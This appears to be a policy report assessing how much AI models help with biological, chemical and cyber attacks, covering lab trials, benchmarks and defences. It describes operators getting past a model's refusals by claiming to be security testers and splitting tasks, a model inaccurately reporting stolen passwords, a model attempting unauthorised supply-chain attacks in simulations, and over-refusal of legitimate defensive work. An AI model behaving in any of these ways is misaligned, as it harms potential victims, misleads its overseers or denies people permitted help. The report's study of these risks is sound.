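Defences take years to build. The White House issued its DNA policy 15 months after the deadline in Trump's executive order, and the policy won't take full effect for almost another year. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets out two targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even then, up to a fifth of suppliers might not screen, so the plan also relies on attackers not knowing which ones those are. Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that layered defences should be in place before AI-enabled biological weapons have proved effective, which leaves little room for such delays.

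Attackers also have an advantage over defenders in some cases. If a company patches 999 of its 1,000 computers, an intruder may need only the one it missed. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines reached the public almost a year after scientists published the virus's genome, a record speed for a new vaccine. An epidemic can kill many people in that time, even if the defences eventually work well.

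Defenders also need to know what to prepare for, and they can learn this from testing. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise model-focused safety, but they still want red-teaming to serve as an early warning. If testers find that a model can carry out a complicated cyberattack from start to finish, defenders can prepare for such attacks. A developer that finds such an ability and can't remove it must either withhold the model or admit to releasing a hacking tool, so it would rather not look. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want third parties to lead this work, which is a reason not to rely on company tests.

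### Do the two policies compete?

Many people support both. In June 2026 researchers, technologists and former officials called for mandatory DNA screening in an open letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces. They wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. AI companies have an obvious interest in rules that fall on another industry, but leaders of American DNA companies also signed.

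The policies do compete for money and expert staff. NIST, for example, has to verify screening software as well as run CAISI. A Congress that passes few laws may not find time for both.

Each policy also reduces the value of the other. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a catastrophic attack in the next decade, and that testing and stronger defences would each halve it. Testing alone would cut the chance by four percentage points. With the defences in place, the chance would be 4%, and testing would cut it by only two points, at the same cost. Good defences therefore weaken the case for compulsory testing, though a two-point cut could still be worth a great deal if the attack would kill millions.

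The sharpest conflict is over the power to block a release. Testing and reporting give defenders useful information, but a ban on releasing an open-weight model would also deprive some of them of a tool they want. Someone who puts resilience first could therefore support a law requiring companies to submit their models for testing but oppose one requiring a licence to release them.

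## How much models help with biological and chemical weapons

If a lack of hands-on skill stops most people from making biological weapons, a chatbot's advice should help a novice little in a laboratory. Researchers have tested this only a few times, more often studying whether models help people answer questions or write plans. Models now help a great deal with both, but the only large laboratory trial so far found no clear effect on whether novices finished the work.

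### Early studies and the first safeguards

In January 2024 OpenAI published a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 biology students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Experts marked their answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the gain in accuracy as mild at most and not statistically significant. Also in January 2024, RAND reported on 15 small teams that planned biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some without. It found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both studies used models from 2023, which were much weaker than today's.

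The Virology Capabilities Test followed in April 2025. It covers practical problems in virology laboratories, and its questions often include a picture to interpret. Virologists answered questions in their own specialties, with 15 to 30 minutes for each, and could use any resource except AI or colleagues. They scored 22.1% on average, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the virologists.

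The virologists' score looks poor partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every true one. Someone who judged each statement correctly 80% of the time would get only 26% of six-statement questions right. Newer models have scored higher, but recent gains have been small. Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in its system card, the safety document published with the model in September 2026. That was about the same as the score for Anthropic's best model in April.

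Anthropic ran its own trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Opus 4 reportedly scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group.

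That ratio compares marks, whereas uplift is defined as a ratio of success rates. A plan that earns 60% of the marks may have no chance of working if the missing 40% includes a fatal mistake. Each group also had only about ten people, so a few unusually good or bad plans could change the ratio considerably.

Anthropic nevertheless released Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, including measures to stop the model from helping with certain weapons tasks. Anthropic called this a precaution, because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training. Since the company chose to add protections unless it could rule out the danger, its decision is weak evidence that the model was dangerous. OpenAI was nearing a similar decision. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors to o3 to reach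 its "high" risk level for biology, and in July the company treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached it.

### Novices at a computer

A broader trial tested mid-2025 models on tasks done entirely at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for some sets. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with or without models.

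Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the tests using only the internet, and novices with models outscored them on three. The models often scored higher without a novice than with one. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

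Only ten people did most of the study's written tests, and the researchers could not rule out that someone in the comparison group secretly used a chatbot. But secret use would have made the measured effect smaller, and the effect is too large for a few unusual participants to explain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 similarly found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible virology protocol as those with only the internet. Together, these results are strong evidence that models help novices with written tasks.

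### Two trials in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The employees had to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein, which takes about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

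Three of the five people with the model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the model group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group but describes only one additional success, which would make two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which may have hidden part of the model's effect.

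The pilot's most useful findings may be about how people and models work together. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech, and it often told them to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to fix the problem, but participants then complained that its long answers slowed them down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the largest trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, on a network that blocked AI tools. Everyone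 received four hours of training in how to use a chatbot before being assigned to a group.

Over eight weeks the participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They used harmless substitutes to work on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first task was a warm-up in measuring liquids. The three core tasks were to keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, and the fifth was to measure genetic material. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They got a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies that included some they didn't need, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

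| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Kept cells alive | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Kept cells alive, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row shows the researchers' main test, which they had chosen in advance, and it shows no benefit from models. Only the last of the three differences is statistically significant, and with about ten such comparisons in the trial, an occasional significant result could arise by chance.

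There are signs of a smaller benefit. People with models kept their cells alive about six days sooner, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

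The gains from using models don't seem to have compounded across the three core tasks, unlike in the earlier example of a five-stage project, where modest help at every stage produced a large gain. If models had independently multiplied the chance of success on each task by 1.42, they would have multiplied the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The researchers estimated that models multiplied it by only 1.32.

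So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without models and 27% with them. They were wrong about both how hard the work was and how much models would help.

The trial's conditions were in some ways easier than an attacker's, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could practise for longer than eight weeks, and would now have better models. In an essay for METR (2026), one of the researchers noted that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a four-person team more than a year. The essay proposes running a new trial about every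 six months, which would still leave the newest models untested at any given time.

### Why high test scores don't carry over

An expert writes the questions on a written test in the right vocabulary, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and recognise a bad answer. The models in the large trial often recommended the wrong DNA or supplies. Participants who used the models placed their first orders sooner than the internet-only group, but were no more likely to order the right things.

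Some participants also used the models poorly. Photographs can help a model identify what went wrong, but 40% of the model group never uploaded one. However, heavier users did no better at keeping cells alive, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

Some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, the people with models became somewhat less confident in them, while the people without models became more convinced that a model would have helped.

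A laboratory project also needs many steps to all go right, whereas a test gives credit for each correct answer. Someone with a 90% chance of completing each of 22 steps, and no second attempts, would finish only about 10% of the time. A model's score on separate questions can therefore double without much changing how many people finish a project.

These explanations partly support the view that tacit knowledge protects against biological weapons. However, more than half of the internet-only group managed to keep cells alive, which was supposed to be a skill that people learn from a mentor. The tasks that stopped most people were assembling DNA and producing the virus. People struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models gave wrong answers, and newer models may answer correctly. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that the tacit-knowledge barrier is overstated and that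 current models can accurately guide a user through making a live virus.

Robots could also take over some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), AI agents matched or beat human experts on computer tasks in biology, and an older OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. *LabApprentice* (November 2026) described Claude Opus 5.5 writing and running the programs for laboratory robots and instruments while people worked at the bench. These systems still need expensive equipment and people who can run it, so they would help a well-equipped group much more than someone working alone at home.

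### Models released in 2026

No one seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026. The newest evidence comes from paper exercises, mostly run by the companies that make the models. Anthropic judges its results against two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

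In April, Anthropic tested how much Claude Mythos Preview helped biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task in 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, and the 10 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but the group's best protocol still had two critical failures.

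Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 failures when it worked alone, so the biologists seem to have added little. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to include a third arm that allows this kind of comparison. The figures are noisy. In an earlier trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using its successor, though they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

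In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with an exercise in crop protection, which is harmless but needs expertise similar to that for biological weapons work. It paired each of six biologists with someone skilled at using AI and asked each pair to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all the pairs with one. The graders estimated that the work, done in 16 hours, would otherwise have taken an average of 72.5 working days.

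Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, with two specialists and three non-specialists. The specialists did slightly better, but the graders still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team in both exercises used a model, so the time saved was estimated rather than measured. But if non-specialists can do nearly as well as specialists, a weapons programme might no longer need to recruit the few people who know a particular field.

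Plans for actual attacks were less impressive. In June, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled AI user, planned a catastrophic biological attack with Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high help at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Reviewers also said that the model's first plans were over-optimistic and that it proposed complicated designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work.

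Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the second threshold but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams and materially improve their chances. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with less apparent doubt. The company says it is difficult to be sure whether either model has crossed the first threshold, and protects both as if they had. It was more definite when it announced changes to the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, writing that the model could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else".

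MCNAIR, a research group that reviewed the September verdict, notes that the verdict depends mostly on weaknesses that people saw in the model during these exercises, such as poor strategic judgment. The panels were small, so a few different reviewers might have changed the verdict. A clearer test may not be possible. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological ability will probably emerge along a spectrum rather than at a single threshold, because an attacker must still acquire materials and do physical work.

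*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study, which Amazon ran with a model it had not yet released. In the study, 527 non-experts planned attacks in one of four areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Some used the model from the start, some used only the internet, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which writers had used the model.

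The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the improvement in radiological plans met that standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a second round of tests the model no longer materially improved those plans.

The biological plans improved the least, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. But Amazon tested a different model on people with much less training, and its strict standard could miss a real improvement. Both results would also be consistent if models help trained biologists more than they help beginners, who are less able to spot mistakes. Chan and colleagues expect people with some university-level biology to benefit more than complete novices for much the same reason.

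### Why there is less evidence on chemical weapons

Only two experts tested Mythos Preview's chemistry abilities. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet, and reported a significant improvement. The attack plans from the chemists who used the model looked plausible on paper, but relied on untested assumptions and on scaling up production in ways the model couldn't work out. In September, two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 as about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero out of four.

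Amazon's study had 137 people in its chemical group, which makes it the best controlled evidence available. It found no technical improvement in the plans and some practical improvement, such as in avoiding the police, when people revised an existing plan. About 69% of the plans written with the model contained instruction that experts considered expert-level, compared with 19% in biology. Good instructions did not make the plans technically better, perhaps because people could find similar instructions online.

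Studies are scarce partly because companies concentrate on the worst possible outcomes, and chemicals don't spread from person to person. In its April tests, Anthropic asked experts to consider biological events much worse than COVID-19 and chemical events with more than 3,000 casualties. All the automated tests in its September system card are about biology, and chemistry has no equally prominent counterpart to the Virology Capabilities Test.

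Laboratory trials would probably also be harder to design for chemistry than for biology. A harmless virus is a good substitute for a dangerous one because people handle the two in much the same way. In chemistry, the danger often comes from the substances themselves, so a safe exercise may leave out much of what makes the real work difficult. The lack of evidence that models help with chemical weapons is therefore partly due to a lack of research.

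### Chatbots and biological design tools

Most of these trials tested general-purpose models, which are trained mainly on text and used for advice. Biological design tools are separate models trained on proteins or genomes. A scientist specifies a property, and the tool generates a sequence that might have it. A novice could do little with the sequence, but a skilled team might use it to make something that doesn't exist in nature. General-purpose models could therefore increase the number of people able to try to make a known weapon, while design tools could increase the harm experts can do.

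AI design tools have progressed quickly. Chan and colleagues report that researchers used them to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that scientists then made and tested. In chemistry, researchers once used a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead, and within hours it listed tens of thousands of candidates. These candidates are still far from being weapons, because someone would have to make the molecules and find out whether they work.

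Rules written for large language models may miss these tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey team looked closely at 57 of the most advanced, and 61.5% of those it considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Biden's order set a much lower computing threshold to cover such models, but Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber abilities.

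General-purpose models have also begun to design proteins. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Mythos Preview, with little human involvement, ran a project to design proteins that attach to chosen targets. About 35% of its designs succeeded, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 general-purpose models to write protein sequences for toxins. Just over half of the highest-scoring model's answers passed computer checks for being both plausible and toxic. Nobody made the proteins, so the checks don't show that any of them would work. But the study does show why testing for refusals is not enough. Ten models refused none of the requests, yet the share of their answers that passed ranged from zero to 24%, because some lacked the ability to write such sequences.

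### Results that would change minds

The large laboratory trial supports people who doubt that models help with biological weapons, but it tested models that are now more than a year old. They should change their minds if a similar trial with current models found a large difference in how many novices finished. The METR essay gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect. With that difference in a trial of the same size, about 17 of 77 novices would finish with models if 5 of 76 again finished without them.

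In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in laboratory success in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. They expected the risk to rise much less than laboratory success, presumably because an attacker also needs materials, a motive and a way to avoid being caught.

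People who fear that models already help could reasonably dismiss another trial in which hardly anyone finished. A trial would be more convincing if it used current models, participants who had spent weeks learning to use them, and a project simple enough that perhaps a third of the internet-only group could complete it. If the group with models still finished at about the same rate as the internet-only group, the danger from novices would look much smaller.

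That would not settle how much models help trained biologists, who can recognise a model's mistakes and already know how to work in a laboratory. Neither laboratory trial included them. A trial in which experienced biologists worked on an unfamiliar problem, with and without a model, would test whether the gains in Anthropic's exercises carry over to laboratory work.

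## How much models help with cyberattacks

The evidence that models help attackers is much stronger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself and testers can have it do so on a simulated network. A novice trying to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help still has to do lab work by hand, such as keeping cells alive. Models now find serious flaws in widely used software, and the best ones can take over a small simulated company network without help. Spies and criminals already use models in real attacks, but it is much less clear whether attackers succeed more often than before, partly because defenders have the same models.

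### The stages of an attack

An attack on a company's network usually has four stages. The attacker finds a flaw in software the company uses, then writes an exploit, which is a program or set of commands that takes advantage of the flaw. The exploit often gives access to only one unimportant computer, so the attacker collects passwords there and uses them to move through the network. Finally, the attacker copies valuable data, or locks it and demands a ransom. Some attackers skip the first two stages by tricking an employee into giving up a password.

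Models can now do at least part of the work at every stage.

| Stage | What models have done | Main limit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Found unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers | People must still check the reports |
| Exploiting it | Turned many known flaws into working attacks | The hardest targets still defeat them |
| Moving through a network | Taken over small simulated networks | Those networks had no active defenders |
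| Taking data | Sorted stolen data by value in a real spying campaign | Models sometimes invent results |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful.

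Human operators chose the targets. Claude scanned the targets' systems, found flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data by intelligence value. The operators approved the move from scanning to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work.

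Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the operators got around this by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their software also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often can't determine how its answers will be used. But the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, a protection that open-weight models lack.

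Claude's reports to the operators were often wrong. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account. The company published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders normally use to look for the same intruder, so outsiders could not check the link to China or the number of victims. It corrected the request rate in its announcement from thousands per second to a few per second. It did not explain how it calculated the 80% to 90% figure, which apparently leaves out building the attack software. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that companies should use AI to defend themselves.

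Even if every detail is right, the account does not measure uplift. The well-funded state group mostly used standard, freely available tools and could have attacked the same targets with its own staff. The model saved the group labour. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. Anthropic also says that less experienced groups may now be able to carry out such attacks, but a campaign by professionals is weak evidence for that.

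### Why defenders need the same skill

To repair a flaw, a defender must first find it and then show that it is real. Defenders usually show this by writing a proof of concept, a small demonstration that triggers the flaw. Some of these demonstrations are very close to a working exploit.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli et al., 2026) tested whether ten models could tell safe requests from risky ones. For each of 430 tasks, the researchers asked for an explanation of a flaw, a proof of concept and an exploit. They counted all explanations as safe and all exploits as risky, and three security experts judged how close each proof of concept came to a usable attack. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused, and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers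 could check.

Two experts who judged the same proof of concept agreed on whether it was safe or risky only 82% of the time, so even a perfectly trained model would refuse some requests that a competent professional considers safe. Such refusals have already hurt a defender. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, leading models refused to help with important parts of the defence, and Hugging Face switched to open-weight models.

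Since attackers and defenders need the same skill, timing largely decides who gains. Suppose a software company repairs a flaw and publishes the patch on 20 March, and a hospital installs it on 20 April. The patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. If an attacker needs six weeks to build a working exploit from the patch, the hospital is safe. If a model cuts that time to two days, the hospital is exposed for 29 days.

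Faster discovery helps whichever side searches first. Faster exploit-writing mostly helps attackers, unless users also install patches faster.

### What Mythos found

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Many were critical, and they included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. Anthropic described three:

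- A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, sat in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.
- Several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers, together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

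Developers have fixed all three. For many of the others, Anthropic published only a digital fingerprint of the details, so that it can later prove what it knew without helping attackers now.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It also expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to have similar models soon, and wanted to give defenders a head start. It gave access for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

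The restrictions have since loosened. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5, in June, but a government order suspended both later that month. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access so that security professionals can apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks.

### Was Mythos really a leap?

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its model sound impressive. In June, the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes the ability to exploit flaws from the ability to find them.

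The evidence supports Anthropic's claims about exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. But Anthropic's partners were spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though a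 flaw is easier to recognise once someone else has found it.

Mythos Preview did much worse on curl, a data-transfer program that its developers had already checked with several AI tools. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the main improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

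If that is right, Mythos improved most at the stage most useful to attackers. Defenders also benefit, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people from checking false reports. But that helps only if someone fixes the flaw and users install the patch.

### Attacks on simulated networks

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two simulated networks that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test whether models can carry out a long attack from start to finish. One, The Last Ones, is a company network with about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In the other, Cooling Tower, the model must complete a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

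AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete takeover of the company network. The table combines those results with later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from a joint evaluation that CAISI (2026) published with AISI in July and updated in August.

| Model | Complete takeovers of The Last Ones |
|---|---|
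| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The two best closed models in the July evaluation | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model | 1 of 10 |

The average number of steps completed, out of 32, also rose, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview and 28.5 for the most capable American models in July. The later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

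Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely. If GPT-5.5 and the later version of Mythos Preview were equally good, Mythos would still finish at least that far ahead by chance nearly one time in five. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between Kimi K3's one success and the best model's seven.

A low success rate is not very reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds three times in ten has about an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Attempts are also cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full run at about $85 for Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might set off an alarm and lead defenders to shut the attacker out.

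AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for triggering alerts. The networks were also designed so that full control was possible. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. However, AISI also limited how much computing each attempt could use, and expected better results with a higher limit.

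AISI also uses shorter tests of particular skills, such as working out how a program operates without its source code. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tests, which no model could do before April 2025. AISI tracks progress by estimating the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 the estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests are now too easy to measure the best models precisely.

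### Newer models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from autumn 2026, appears to be another large improvement. The security firm Irregular tested it with OpenAI's cooperation on 226 challenges that use real systems. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges.

OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These results came from a version for approved users, which has different settings from the ordinary product.

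Before the release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cyber ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI's statement, like Anthropic's similar one about biology, is only weak evidence of danger. Irregular's results suggest that the hardest targets were still beyond the model.

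AISI's published finding on Astra is more about how the model behaves than what it can do. In September, AISI found that Astra attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. These attacks tamper with software that other people install. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one of its own cyber tests in July, in which agents tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

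### How soon attackers catch up

Defenders' head start over attackers who use open-weight models is shrinking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released during most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July, about three months after AISI announced the first success by Mythos Preview. But it is further behind in writing exploits. On the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, the most capable models were able to run any code they liked in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did, even though its safeguards did not stop it from trying. An attacker using Kimi K3 might therefore do well against a network full of old, unpatched flaws but badly against up-to-date software.

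In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the companies sell AI or security products, but the warning fits AISI's measurements.

### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Software companies can fix most flaws with a patch. A mathematical weakness in an encryption method is harder to fix because it affects every product that uses the method, and the method must be replaced in all of them.

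On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) says the weaknesses have always existed and are not an immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

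The companies did not say which methods have the weaknesses, how an attack would work or exactly when they made the discoveries. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The government had already issued two warnings on 2 December that seemed to disagree. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that three agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA's notice described "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive information. Both could be right, because a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so even a slow, expensive attack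 could endanger military secrets without threatening online banking. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption in general was not about to collapse.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, partly confirmed the story on 3 December, telling journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned methods in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the methods, but he said the discovery was separate from a theoretical attack on next-generation encryption that Anthropic had published that week.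 Confirmation from a second government makes the claim more credible, but it is unclear how far the British checked the mathematics themselves.

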